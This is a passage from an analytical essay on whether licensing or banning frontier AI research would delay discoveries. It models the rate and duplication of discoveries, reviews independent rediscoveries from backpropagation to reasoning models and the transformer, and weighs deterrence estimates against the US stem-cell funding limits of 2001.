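|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Average in Sequeira and Neves | 7 months | 11 months |
| 0.39 | Chess software, Erdil and colleagues | 8 months | 19 months |
| 0.5 | Illustration | 9 months | 27 months |
| 0.75 | Assumption in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | 11 months | 4.7 years |
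| 1 | No duplication | 13 months | 10 years |
| 1.4 | AI subfields, Chan and colleagues | 18 months | 33 years |

Under the weaker licence, the choice of λ changes the delay by less than a year, but under the stricter one the delay depends almost entirely on λ. If λ were 0.2, a government could stop 95% of the world's research on a problem and delay the discovery by only five months. This is the best support that growth economics gives to the futility argument.

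The low figures are less trustworthy at that extreme, though, because they come from periods when research effort was mostly growing, and nobody has measured what happens when 95% of a field stops work. Chan and colleagues judge, without having measured it, that AI progress would probably "slow dramatically" if its researchers were ten times fewer or slower. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, by Greenblatt and Lifland, uses a similar thought experiment about a laboratory with fewer researchers and less time. With λ at 0.5, a tenfold cut in numbers leaves 32% of the progress, while making everyone ten times slower leaves 10%. A licence cuts numbers but takes no time away from the people who remain, so intuitions about slow laboratories exaggerate its effect.

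### Ideas that stay unfound

If the number of people who find an idea in some period follows a Poisson distribution with mean m, the chance that nobody finds it is e^(−m). In the same example, a rate of two a year gives three expected finders in eighteen months and a 5% chance that everyone misses the idea. If q is 0.46, the expected number falls to 1.38 and the chance of a miss rises to 25%. If q is 0.05, the chance of a miss is 86%.

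Suppose there are a hundred such ideas, and researchers at full effort find 95 of them in eighteen months, many of them several times over. With 46% of the effort they still find 75, because much of the lost work would only have repeated somebody else's. With 5% they find 14. The first cut removes more than half the effort but only about a fifth of the discoveries, which is equivalent to a λ of about 0.3. Between 46% and 5%, the equivalent λ is about 0.76, because few duplicates are left to lose. An exponent that economists estimated in a crowded field would therefore understate how many discoveries would be lost if nearly all the effort were removed. If duplication works like this, the critics' case for a very strict licence is stronger than the low published exponents imply.

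Clancy uses the overlap rates from academic research to estimate how likely it is that someone else will eventually publish an idea that a researcher drops. Suppose the chance stays at 2–3% a year. After 20 years, the chance that nobody has published it is between 0.97^20 and 0.98^20, or 54–67%. If the 2–3% instead covers two years, because a typical project takes that long, the range rises to 74–82%. But important ideas attract more searchers. At 10% a year, Clancy's illustrative figure, only 12% of ideas would remain unpublished after 20 years.

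Adding a licence changes the result for the 10% case considerably. With no allowance for duplication, 38% of those ideas would still be unfound after 20 years if q is 0.46, and 90% if q is 0.05. An obscure idea may have only one person looking for it, and the licence in the running example has a 54% chance of stopping that person.

Clancy points out that the yearly chance of duplication could rise as surrounding knowledge fills in, or fall as researchers move on to other subjects. The Cold War offers a rough test, since Soviet and American mathematicians worked in partial isolation for decades. In Moscow, Andrey Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold built up fields that American mathematicians worked on much less than their numbers would suggest. When contact resumed, Persi Diaconis of Harvard took a problem that had stumped him for 20 years to a Soviet mathematician, and learned that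 Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems. This suggests that a large and able research community can miss things for a long time. Still, Clancy notes that the 2–3% figure, taken literally, implies that most Soviet ideas would have been unknown in an isolated America. He does not know whether they were, since the best ones may have crossed the border or Americans may have found them independently.

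### When prerequisites set the date

The futility argument starts from the claim that ideas become findable when their prerequisites arrive. Suppose an idea needs chips that will not exist for five years, and the search then takes six months. A licence with q at 0.46 still delays the idea by seven months, because it lengthens the search without changing when the chips arrive. But a licence that expires before the chips arrive is a burden for five years and does not delay the idea. Prerequisites therefore matter a good deal to when a licence is worth having, but they eliminate the delay only if the search that follows takes almost no time.

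A more serious difficulty is that the search may not be a matter of luck. Suppose 20 groups start work on the day the chips arrive, and each is equally likely to finish at any time between 10 and 14 months later. On average, the first group finishes after 10.2 months and the second about six days later. If a licence stops 19 of the groups, the remaining one finishes after 12 months on average, so removing 95% of the effort delays the discovery by less than two months. Dividing the original 10.2 months by 0.05 would have given a wait of 17 years. A licence can lengthen only the part of the wait that depends on luck, and here the work takes at least ten months however many groups attempt it.

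Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains why research often has such a fixed part. Engineers who want to double a robot factory's productivity must identify an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times, and adding more engineers would not let them finish in ten minutes. In Trammell's model, progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research effort or the ability to divide the work and recombine it. If effort is plentiful, a government could stop some researchers without slowing progress, until so few remained that effort became the scarcer factor. That would support the argument that mild licensing is futile. But Trammell thinks effort has usually been scarcer, in which case cuts would slow progress at once.

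Different kinds of AI research probably fall on different sides of this line. Making a known design work at a larger scale seems to take a predictable amount of time, so several competent teams should finish at about the same time. Seeing that a neglected method can work seems to depend more on chance, so the number of researchers trying matters. Trammell proposes an experiment that could help settle the question. It would give larger and larger populations of AI agents a well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measure how much further they get in a fixed time. The results would also show when extra agents begin to repeat one another's work.

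### Unequal ideas, unequal searchers

An average discovery rate can hide large differences between ideas. Suppose the hundred ideas still have three expected finders each on average, but half have 5.9 and half have 0.1. At full effort, researchers now miss 45% of the ideas, almost all of them unpopular. A licence that lowers q to 0.46 raises the share missed to 51%. That is an increase of only six percentage points, compared with 20 when all the ideas were equal, because researchers still find most of the popular ideas and would have missed most of the others anyway. The long tails that Li and colleagues found suggest that real ideas are unequal in something like this way. That supports the futility argument against moderate licences, but not against very strict ones, since at q = 0.05 researchers miss about 87% of the ideas in either case.

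Unequal ideas also distort the gaps historians measure. Once a discovery is public, most rivals stop, so a gap appears in the record only if the second finder was already close behind. Suppose the true average gap would be two years if nobody heard about anyone else's success, but only gaps of less than a year are recorded. The average recorded gap would then be five and a half months. Anyone who used it to predict the effect of a licence would understate the delay by a factor of more than four. This is one of the critics' better arguments, and it applies to any list of near-simultaneous discoveries, however accurate the dates.

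Researchers also differ in how likely they are to make the discovery, so c should measure a country's share of the chance of discovery, not its share of researchers. If the licensing countries have 60% of the researchers but 90% of the chance of success, and the licence stops 90% of that, q is 0.19 instead of 0.46 and the six-month wait becomes 32 months. But the delay is shorter if the few people who evade the licence are the most able.

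Searchers also do not act independently. They read the same papers and often try the same things first, which is a reason to expect a low λ. When many groups share an approach, losing most of them causes little delay, but losing the only group with a different approach could cause a long one. Trammell makes a related point about AI researchers, suggesting that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. If unusual approaches tend to come from outside large, established laboratories, a licence that favoured those laboratories might cause more delay than we would expect from its effect on headcount.

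### Delays along a chain of ideas

A new ability often needs several ideas, and the delay from licensing depends on how they fit together. If it needs five in succession, each with an average wait of six months, the average total wait is 30 months at full effort and 65 months with q at 0.46. Licensing then delays each idea by only seven months but the final result by almost three years. If the groups can look for all five at the same time, the average wait for the last one rises from about 14 months to 30. If any one of the five would do, the average wait rises only from five weeks to eleven. The futility argument is therefore weaker when an ability needs a long chain of ideas and stronger when any of several ideas would do.

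The delay can level off as the chain gets longer. In Jones's equation, when β is above zero, slower progress leaves easier ideas for the researchers who remain, which partly makes up for their smaller numbers. If the remaining effort then grows at the same yearly rate as total effort would have, the delay levels off at the time it takes for the remaining effort to grow back to the original total. λ affects how quickly progress falls behind, but not the final delay.

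The length of the delay then depends on how fast the unlicensed effort can grow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that research effort grew 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2015. At that rate, cutting effort to 46% would eventually put technology about 18 years behind. If effort doubled every year, the same cut would put it only 13 months behind, and a cut to 5% would put it a little over four years behind.

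## How often AI algorithms have been found twice, and how far apart

If several groups are close to an idea, a second group should find it soon after the first. The time between independent discoveries of the same AI algorithm therefore gives some indication of how long a licence could hold an idea back. Five of the best-known cases are below.

| Idea | Finders and dates | Interval | What the later finders knew |
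|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Linnainmaa 1970; Werbos 1971; Rumelhart about 1982; Parker 1985; LeCun 1985–87 | About 11 years from Werbos to Rumelhart | Rumelhart did not know of the earlier work |
| Variational autoencoder | Kingma and Welling, 20 December 2013; Rezende, Mohamed and Wierstra, 16 January 2014 | 27 days | The two groups worked independently |
| Neural image captioning | Baidu and UCLA, 4 October 2014; Toronto, 10 November; Google, 17 November; Stanford, 7 December | 64 days from first to last | All had read much the same earlier papers |
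| Sparse autoencoders for language models | Cunningham and colleagues, 15 September 2023; Anthropic, 4 October 2023 | 19 days | Both could read an interim report from December 2022 |
| Reasoning trained by reinforcement learning | OpenAI's o1-preview, 12 September 2024; DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5, January 2025 | About four months | They knew that it worked and roughly how, but not the recipe |

Most of these are dates of publication, because groups seldom record the day on which they had an idea.

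### Backpropagation

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units, and each connection between units has a strength, called a weight. To train the network, a programmer needs to know how a small change in each weight would change the network's error. Testing the weights one at a time would take a million runs for a network with a million weights. Backpropagation computes the effects of all the weights in one pass. It works out how the error depends on the last layer, uses that result to do the same for the layer before, and continues back to the first layer.

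It is sensible to treat backpropagation as findable from about 1960, when Henry Kelley and Arthur Bryson were doing similar calculations to solve control problems in engineering. Its mathematics is the chain rule of calculus, which Leibniz wrote down in 1676, but counting from then would be very generous. In 1962 Frank Rosenblatt, a pioneer of neural networks, wrote about "back-propagating" errors but did not know how to do it. His units were either on or off, so a tiny change in a weight usually left a unit's output unchanged and the calculation returned zero.

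Seppo Linnainmaa described the modern form of backpropagation in his 1970 master's thesis in Helsinki, as a general way to differentiate a computer calculation. Paul Werbos worked it out in 1971, during his doctorate at Harvard, while trying to put Freud's "flow of psychic energy" into mathematics. He included it in his 1974 thesis but struggled to publish it elsewhere until 1981. David Rumelhart derived it again in about 1982, taught it to people around him, and published it in 1985 and 1986. David Parker also described it in 1985. Yann LeCun published a related procedure that same year and developed it in his 1987 thesis.

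At least five people found some version of backpropagation, as the futility argument predicts. But eleven years passed between Werbos's version and Rumelhart's, a delay that would be very useful to a regulator.

The discovery rate clearly wasn't constant. Few people worked on neural networks in the 1970s, and for a decade almost nobody used what Werbos had found. There were good reasons not to try backpropagation. Nobody could guarantee that it would find the best weights rather than just a set that small changes could not improve. Physiologists also believed that real neurons send all-or-nothing signals, which provide no gradient to follow. Once interest revived in the 1980s, three groups published within about a year, and in 1987 Luis Almeida and Fernando Pineda separately extended the method to networks with loops. Computers had also improved, so the growth in the number of researchers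 doesn't explain the whole change. Still, this is fairly good evidence that the size of a field affects how soon its members rediscover an idea and whether anyone notices.

### Gaps of a few weeks

The shortest gaps are recent. A variational autoencoder is a network that learns to compress each example, such as an image, into a short list of numbers and then to rebuild the example from them. The compression is partly random, which makes training awkward, because it is unclear how a random draw would have changed if a weight had been slightly different. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013), by Diederik Kingma and Max Welling, gets round this by moving the randomness outside the network:

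z = g(ε, φ, x)

Here x is the example, φ the weights of the compressing network, z the compressed version, and ε random noise whose distribution depends on neither x nor φ. In the usual form, the network produces an average μ and a spread σ, and z = μ + σε. If μ is 2, σ is 0.5 and the noise is 1.2, z is 2.6. With the noise held fixed, raising μ by 0.1 would raise z by 0.1, and raising σ by 0.1 would raise z by 0.12, so backpropagation works as usual.

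Danilo Rezende, Shakir Mohamed and Daan Wierstra posted the same trick 27 days after Kingma and Welling. They could hardly have developed the method, run the experiments and written the paper in that time. Kingma and Welling's own *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) credits both groups. This is one of the clearest cases of independent discovery in AI. If 27 days were the typical gap for such ideas, and groups did not duplicate one another's work, the average wait would be about two months under a licence that left 46% of the research effort running, and about 18 months under one that left 5%.

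The image-captioning systems of late 2014 are a less clear case. Each joined a network that recognises images to one that generates text, so that it could describe a picture. Four groups posted such systems within about nine weeks, and teams at Berkeley and Microsoft posted similar work in the same period. The starting date is arguable, because the Toronto group had published an earlier captioning model that summer. The groups' independence is also arguable, and one sceptic questioned it because the researchers behind the four papers cited so many of the same works and probably shared recent teachers.

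The objection about shared reading matters only if licensing would also have stopped the papers that all four groups had read. A licence that stopped just one group would have left three others who had read the same papers, and captioning would have arrived when it did. Those papers included work on image recognition from 2012 and on machine translation from earlier in 2014. Without them, all four groups would probably have finished later.

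Sparse autoencoders depend less on recent papers, because neuroscientists had used the underlying method, sparse coding, since the 1990s. Single units in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, which makes the model hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder describes the activity of many units as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary, and each item is more likely to have one recognisable meaning. In December 2022 a small group at the company Conjecture posted an interim report on using the method to separate the meanings mixed together in a neural network's units. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues published results on language models in September 2023, and Anthropic published its own 19 days later. The idea was already public when both groups published, so the short gap shows that two teams could carry out a known plan at about the same speed, but it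 is weaker evidence that both would have thought of the plan themselves.

### Reasoning models and the clue in a visible success

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI disclosed in the announcement that it had trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and the training strengthens whatever led to good ones. It also showed that accuracy kept rising with more of this training and with more time spent reasoning. But OpenAI did not publish the details of its training method, and it hid the full reasoning from users.

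The Chinese company DeepSeek previewed a reasoning model ten weeks later. In January 2025 it released DeepSeek-R1 and a paper explaining the training. Moonshot, another Chinese company, released Kimi k1.5 on the same day. The two training methods were similar, and simpler than many outsiders had guessed. Both companies gave a model problems with checkable answers, rewarded it for correct ones and let it reason at length. Neither used a search through possible next steps or a second model to grade each step. In a DeepSeek version that skipped the usual training on worked examples, the score on a difficult school mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

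DeepSeek and Moonshot appear to have found this recipe separately and at almost the same time, so their work counts as a multiple. The four months between OpenAI and its rivals are harder to interpret, because the rivals already knew that reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning would work. OpenAI had known for longer. Press reports of a secret project called Q*, which most observers take to be the forerunner of o1, appeared in November 2023. No other company released anything comparable in the next ten months, but DeepSeek did so only ten weeks after o1-preview came out. This contrast suggests that the release helped DeepSeek but doesn't establish it, because DeepSeek had already published work on reinforcement learning for mathematics in February 2024, and everyone's underlying models were improving during the year.

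A clue about which approach works could make rediscovery much faster. Suppose that 20 groups want to solve a problem and that only one of ten plausible approaches works. If the groups spread out evenly, two of them are on the right approach. If each of those has a discovery rate of 0.1 a year, the average wait is five years. If a rival then releases a product that reveals which approach works, and all 20 groups switch to it, the average wait falls to six months. Treating those six months as the natural wait for rediscovery would understate it by a factor of ten. If the product reveals only that some approach works, the groups stay spread out, although more may join and fewer will give up.

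Eliezer Yudkowsky expects AI progress to come in large jumps and Paul Christiano expects it to be more gradual, but in a written debate in 2021 they agreed that repeating an achievement is much easier than making it first. They were discussing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Yudkowsky doubted that the few researchers previously working on the problem would have thought of DeepMind's approach, and believed that the people who built an open version had at least a rough description of it. David Baker's laboratory in Seattle came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy within about seven months of DeepMind's announcement, after its researchers heard DeepMind outline the method at a conference.

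Knowing that something has been achieved does not always help others reproduce it. In the seventeenth century, Antonie van Leeuwenhoek publicly reported seeing microorganisms through his microscopes but kept his lens-making method secret. Equally powerful microscopes did not become generally available for many years.

In their report on protecting AI companies' ideas, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this property observability, meaning whether outsiders can detect or infer an idea from a system's behaviour or other external signs. They give reasoning models as an example of a concept that outsiders easily notice and reverse-engineer. A subtle training trick that leaves no obvious trace in the finished model is at the other extreme. Many ideas fall in between. Outsiders may be able to infer part of a model's design from its published test scores, its answers and how quickly it produces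 them. Observability also makes rediscovery harder to distinguish from copying. The report attributes DeepSeek's success partly to distillation from reasoning models, which means training one model on another's output. If the other model belongs to a rival, the imitator gets some of the benefit of an idea without working it out.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the time an idea stays valuable its shelf life, which can end when somebody else finds the idea or a better one replaces it. They think that some ideas give an advantage for only weeks, while others might remain uniquely valuable for years. The intervals in the table cover about the same range, from 19 days to 11 years. But the researchers' range is a judgement, based on a literature search and on a workshop and interviews with 20 experts, who concentrated on how thieves might get hold of ideas and how companies could stop them.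 The researchers recognise that the likelihood of independent discovery should affect how closely a company guards an idea, but they leave others to estimate that likelihood.

Dates of rediscovery also leave out substitutes. If a better method replaces a restricted one, the old idea is obsolete and AI has advanced, but no rediscovery appears in the record.

### Would somebody else have invented the transformer?

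Researchers at Google published the transformer in June 2017. Its importance is widely accepted, but people disagree about how much later someone else would have invented it.

The standard networks for text before 2017 were recurrent. They read one word at a time and carried forward a running summary, from which early details tended to disappear. In a transformer, each word can draw directly on every other word through a mechanism called attention. The network gives every word three lists of numbers: a query for what it is looking for, a key for what it has to offer, and a value for the information it passes on. The calculation is

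attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values. QKᵀ scores how well each query matches each key. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of a key, keeps the scores from growing too large. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. If a word has scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three other words, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so it takes most of its information from the word with the highest score.

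In the discussion that followed the debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano, one commentator argued that nothing comparable to the transformer was on the way. Researchers had hardly ever built recurrent language models with more than about 100 million weights, because larger ones improved too little to justify the extra computing. The commentator argued that without the transformer, OpenAI would have spent $10 million on a giant recurrent network, been disappointed and gone no further. Language modelling would have become a mature technology that needed a new approach to advance. The commentator considered the question already settled, since no rival design had come along to keep the trend going.

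The reply was that nobody can observe a counterfactual "by simply looking". When the transformer appeared, many researchers were already combining attention with recurrent networks, an approach dating from 2014. Anyone who imagines a world without the transformer therefore has to say what else is missing. Perhaps attention never caught on, or it did but nobody thought of letting the words in a sentence attend to one another. The most popular kind of recurrent network was the LSTM, and Christiano himself summed up the transformer's intellectual history as "take the LSTM out of the LSTM with attention".

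The reply is more convincing here. After 2017 most researchers stopped trying to improve recurrent networks because transformers worked better, so we would expect to see no rival whether or not researchers would otherwise have found one. This is the problem with forestalled multiples again. One person in a related discussion was about 80% confident that researchers could match the best language models within three years without transformers. Another disagreed, because people had already tried for years before 2017 and now had less incentive to continue.

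A few people did continue. *Language Modeling on One GPU*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a recurrent network built by Stephen Merity that nearly matched the best results of its time after less than a day's training on a single graphics chip. It used one attention unit, where a transformer has many, so it is better evidence that recurrent networks had room to improve than that researchers could have done without attention. In December 2023, six and a half years after the transformer, Albert Gu and Tri Dao published Mamba, a design without attention that matched transformers of similar size at up to about three billion weights. Researchers might have found an alternative sooner if they had badly needed one, but Gu and Dao also benefited from what people had learned from transformers.

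Other groups were close in 2017. A month before the transformer paper, researchers at Facebook published a translation system that also gave up recurrence, mainly to make better use of parallel chips. They replaced it with convolution, in which each layer processes a few neighbouring words at a time, and kept attention as a supplement. They had the same motive and most of the same parts, but they didn't drop convolution and rely on attention alone.

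*You Could've Invented Transformers*, a sketch for a tutorial by the writer Gwern, tries to make that step look natural. It starts with counts of short word sequences, then replaces the words with lists of numbers so that the model can treat similar words alike. A network then slides along the text, processing a few words at a time. To let distant words affect one another, the sketch extends the network's input to the whole text, first with fixed weights and then with weights that depend on the words. This gives attention. A few additions, such as a marker for each word's position, complete the design.

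Gwern calls this an imaginary history and believes that the real discovery took "a huge amount of trial-and-error". He considers the step to attention the trickiest and says it is not obvious. The sketch's support for the futility argument is also weakened because some of its steps came after the transformer, and the route looks easy partly because people worked backwards from the transformer to build it. MLP-Mixer, the network that mixes the whole text with fixed weights, was published in 2021, and its designers apparently arrived at it by asking how much of a transformer they could remove.

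The size of the improvement also doesn't show how long anyone else would have taken to find the transformer. Ho and colleagues' estimate of two years' worth of progress measures how much computing the transformer saved, and even that saving is uncertain. Christiano understood the original paper to show a tenfold gain for translation into French and a hundredfold gain for German, which surprised him. Another reader recalculated the gain from the same paper and got anything from nothing to more than 300-fold, depending on the method.

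Somebody would probably have dropped recurrence within a few years, given the interest in attention and the pressure to use parallel chips. But the evidence is compatible with a delay of either one year or five, and the length of the delay is what matters to a regulator.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether discoveries like this will continue. Christiano thought that big wins by small teams become rarer as a field grows, and he saw the ability to train deep networks as an accumulation of modest ideas, "mostly developed in different places". Yudkowsky thought that general AI would need at least one more big idea, perhaps as many as four, and doubted that people were being paid to look for such ideas when safer work was available. A partial licence will achieve little if Christiano is right, because each advance has many potential finders. On Yudkowsky's view, the crucial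 ideas may have very few, even in an enormous industry. Reasoning models fit Christiano's view somewhat better, since the idea came from one of the largest laboratories and others were already working on similar ideas.

### Ideas that waited

Some AI ideas went undiscovered or unused for years after they became possible. Modern neural networks commonly use units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Kunihiko Fukushima used such units in 1969, but they became standard only after about 2010, when researchers found that they made deep networks much easier to train. In the early 1990s Jürgen Schmidhuber described networks that rewrite some of their own weights as they process input, a method mathematically close to a simplified form of attention. Few people saw at first what either idea was good for. Licensing could hardly have delayed these discoveries, but it might have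 delayed the larger field that eventually used them.

A better test of the futility argument is an idea that nobody published for more than two years, although many people had a strong reason to look for it. In January 2020 researchers at OpenAI published a paper on how to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more training text. It recommended spending most of any increase on the model. Plenty of people were searching for improvements, but they had all read this paper, and laboratories around the world followed its advice. In March 2022 DeepMind found that the model and the training text should grow at about the same rate. Its 70-billion-weight model Chinchilla outperformed one four times the size that had used the same amount of computing. In the meantime, companies had spent heavily on models that were too big for the text they learned from. Some may have noticed and kept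 quiet, but many of the largest models published in that period still had the flaw.

Another idea needed no model training. Language models solve more problems when prompted to write out the intermediate steps. Anyone with access to OpenAI's GPT-3 could have discovered this from the middle of 2020, and some hobbyists playing text games did. A licence aimed at laboratories would not have stopped them. Researchers at Google published the well-known paper on it in January 2022. The discovery therefore came very soon after it became possible if the hobbyists count, and about a year and a half after if only published research does.

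Some people have searched for "highly counterfactual" discoveries, which nobody else was close to making. They look for work that was neglected long after publication, or for discoveries that a small community of experts all say they were nowhere near making. Claude Shannon's theory of information is a popular candidate, because nobody seems to have come much closer to its central ideas in the 20 years after Harry Nyquist's early work. Other candidates turn out not to qualify. Two radio astronomers at Bell Labs found the radiation left over from the Big Bang, apparently by accident, but a group at Princeton was already building equipment to look for it.

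Gregor Mendel's laws of heredity show why the concept of a singleton is awkward. He published them in 1866, more than 30 years before several biologists rediscovered them in 1900. But few people noticed his work until then, so his being first may have made little difference to genetics. The ideas easiest to identify as singletons are those that others ignored, and being ignored made them the least likely to have changed anything. A regulator would most like to know about ideas that were both rare and immediately useful, but those are hard to tell from forestalled multiples.

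Suggestions from AI and neighbouring theory include Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory, a mathematical account of why some statistical models generalise well, and Scott Garrabrant's logical induction, a way to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. The evidence for each is mostly that a well-informed person knows of nobody else who was close to discovering it. Neither has yet made AI systems much more capable, so neither would have been an obvious target for licensing.

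### Why the table cannot give a rate

Four of the five intervals in the table are shorter than five months. The table includes only discoveries that were made more than once, so these intervals don't show how long rediscovery in AI usually takes. Chinchilla's rule and the transformer are excluded, for example, because no known rival published either one independently.

The contrast between the eleven years for backpropagation and the 27 days for variational autoencoders is also misleading. News travelled slowly in the 1970s, and Rumelhart had not heard of Werbos, so he could still make the discovery independently a decade later. AI researchers now post papers online as soon as they finish them, and everyone in the field sees an important result within days. This leaves little time for anyone else to discover it independently, so nearly every recent gap has to be short, however long rediscovery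 would otherwise have taken.

Conference deadlines also bring publication dates closer together. Several of the captioning papers appeared within days of the November deadline for a major computer vision conference, so teams that had the idea months apart may have posted it in the same week.

Secrecy biases the record in the opposite direction. If two companies separately find a training trick that leaves no visible trace, and neither publishes it, outsiders never learn that it was found twice. As the leading laboratories publish less, more of their duplicate discoveries must be going unrecorded, and some of their discoveries that appear to have been made only once may also have been made elsewhere.

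There seems to be no census of AI ideas that could correct for any of this. AI has no archive like the Protein Data Bank, and its researchers don't agree on what counts as one idea. One could start by listing every component of a current open model, including the dull ones, and finding out who else was working on each at the time. That list would at least not have been compiled by looking for coincidences. Finding the duplicates that were never published would also require dated records of experiments from inside several competing companies.

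## What licensing does to the number of people searching

The gaps between past discoveries arose when anyone could join the search. A research licence would limit who could join, so its effect depends on how many researchers would stop and how well the others could continue without them.

### Why researchers would stop

A licence could work without sending many researchers to prison. Most of them depend on an employer for their salary and their computers, and a company that openly broke the law would put its investors' money at risk. Scher expects investment in restricted research to shrink for this reason, and the work to carry a stigma once it is a crime.

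The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues lets each country choose its own penalties, provided they are severe enough to deter. One of their precedents, the Atomic Energy Act, made unauthorised disclosures punishable by fines and imprisonment. Scher and colleagues also suggest that governments could explore treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. But they think governments could begin with funding and publication, since most researchers "want to be law-abiding, gainfully employed citizens".

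Unemployment could also drive experts into forbidden work. After the Soviet Union collapsed, governments worried that its weapons scientists would sell their skills, and in 1994 they set up the International Science and Technology Center to pay them for peaceful research. Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for supporting AI researchers who lose their jobs. Their proposed agreement would also allow inspectors to track where these researchers work. Many would probably move to applied AI, which the agreement would not restrict, and some might discover restricted ideas there by accident. Search effort would then fall by less than the number of job changes would imply.

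The supply of newcomers would fall more slowly. The draft agreement bans teaching prohibited research, and students would have little reason to specialise in something no employer could legally use. *Opportunity Cost Case Studies BSAT Regulations and DURC Policies* (Berger, 2018), part of a project on the costs of American rules for dangerous pathogens, lists lost training and career development among the possible indirect costs, along with abandoned research. If 10% of a field's researchers leave each year and nobody replaces them, 59% remain after five years and 35% after ten. The remaining research effort could therefore keep falling for years after licensing began, unless AI systems did the missing people's work.

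### Estimates of how many would remain

Scher informally estimates that a ban under the international agreement would reduce effort on frontier AI research to about 1–10% of its earlier level. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on how credible enforcement is. He bases it on the threat of prosecution, stigma and lost investment, without a survey or a model.

The average wait for a discovery depends heavily on λ. If an idea would take six months to find at full effort, and nobody duplicates anyone else's work (λ = 1), the average wait is five years with 10% of the effort and fifty years with 1%. If λ is 0.5, the waits are 19 months and five years.

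Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a more confident figure on the website of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think a ban on publishing clever new AI algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9% of people and nearly all companies. They accept that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms in private, and that some might form an underground network. They would leave the remaining 0.1% to the police and intelligence agencies, and point out that those people would get far less academic funding than researchers get now.

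Scher's estimate measures research effort, while the 99.9% figure measures people who might otherwise publish. A few people with a large budget could make up 0.1% of researchers and 5% of the effort. The 99.9% figure is useful only if it refers to people with the necessary skills, which is unclear. Almost nobody in the general population could invent a better training method, so deterring 99.9% of the public would mean little. The two estimates are also not independent opinions, because Scher, Yudkowsky and Soares all work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt.

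Scher and colleagues give several figures for the number of people with the relevant skills. They counted 2,708 contributors named in publications about six leading models, from OpenAI, Google, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. They put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000, to allow for those that publish no such lists, including Anthropic and xAI. A much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, may be critical. David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to develop a frontier model. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions know the basics. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall figure for the researchers who matter.

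If the 99.9% applied to these groups, about five of the 5,000 company staff would carry on, or about 70 of the conference-goers. An intelligence agency could plausibly watch that many people if it knew who they were. But the contributor lists show who builds large models today, and the next important idea may come from someone else. For example, the hobbyists who discovered that language models reason better step by step would not have been on any of those lists.

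### A limit on money: embryonic stem cells

In August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, but only on existing cell lines. Most of those lines were contaminated with mouse cells, which made them less useful for medicine. Scientists could still use private or state money to study newer lines, but anyone who also had a federal grant needed a separate laboratory for that work. Fred Gage, who studied how such cells become brain cells, complained about the time and resources this took. "I would say that I'm limiting my effort in this field," he says in The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*.

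Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured how common this response was. They counted the later papers that cited 16 important early papers on human embryonic stem cells, separating American from foreign work, and did the same for RNA interference, a method of switching genes off. Both fields had taken off in 1998 after American breakthroughs, but the new policy affected only stem cells. If American research fell further behind foreign research in stem cells than in RNA interference, the extra shortfall was probably due to the policy.

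American output was about 51% lower than this comparison predicted in 2001, 59% lower in 2002–2003 and 29% lower in 2004–2007. By 2007 Furman and colleagues could no longer detect a difference, although that is weaker evidence than a measured recovery. The fall in 2001 began too early for the August policy to explain all of it. Furman and colleagues attribute part of it to uncertainty after the 2000 election, when the new administration froze grant applications that its predecessor had invited.

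This was a large response to a policy that prohibited no research, and it makes large reductions under a criminal ban more believable. But even at its lowest, in 2003, American output was about 40% of the expected level, far above Scher's 1–10%. It also recovered within a few years, too soon for a government that wanted the reduction to last decades.

The recovery was uneven. Over the whole period, output fell by about 33% at the top 25 American universities and 46% at other American institutions, and the top universities recovered almost completely. Harvard founded a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. American scientists who worked with foreign partners also did better, and their joint output fell significantly only in 2001. *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune*, an opinion article in The Scientist, argued that the federal limits had increased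 total funding by drawing in states, companies and charities. State grants can't explain the start of the recovery, though, because New Jersey, the first state to pay out research grants, did so only in December 2005.

It is less clear whether the world lost any research. Furman and colleagues report that worldwide stem-cell output did not differ significantly from that of the comparison field. But given how they set up their equation, this result strictly describes work outside the United States. If foreign scientists kept pace with the comparison field while Americans fell behind, the world did lose some research for several years. The method also counts only work that built on the 16 early papers, so it could miss scientists who moved to an entirely new approach.

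Furman and colleagues expect scientists to find ways round a restriction most often when the field is exciting, other money is available and they disagree with the reason for the rule. AI clearly meets the first two conditions, and many of its researchers would probably disagree with the reason for licensing. A licence that controlled only public grants would therefore do little in a field that companies pay for. But if a licence applied whoever was paying, researchers could not get round it by switching to other funding, as Harvard did, so the speed of the stem-cell recovery is a poor guide to the effect of such a licence.

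### A licence that nearly everyone gets: dangerous pathogens

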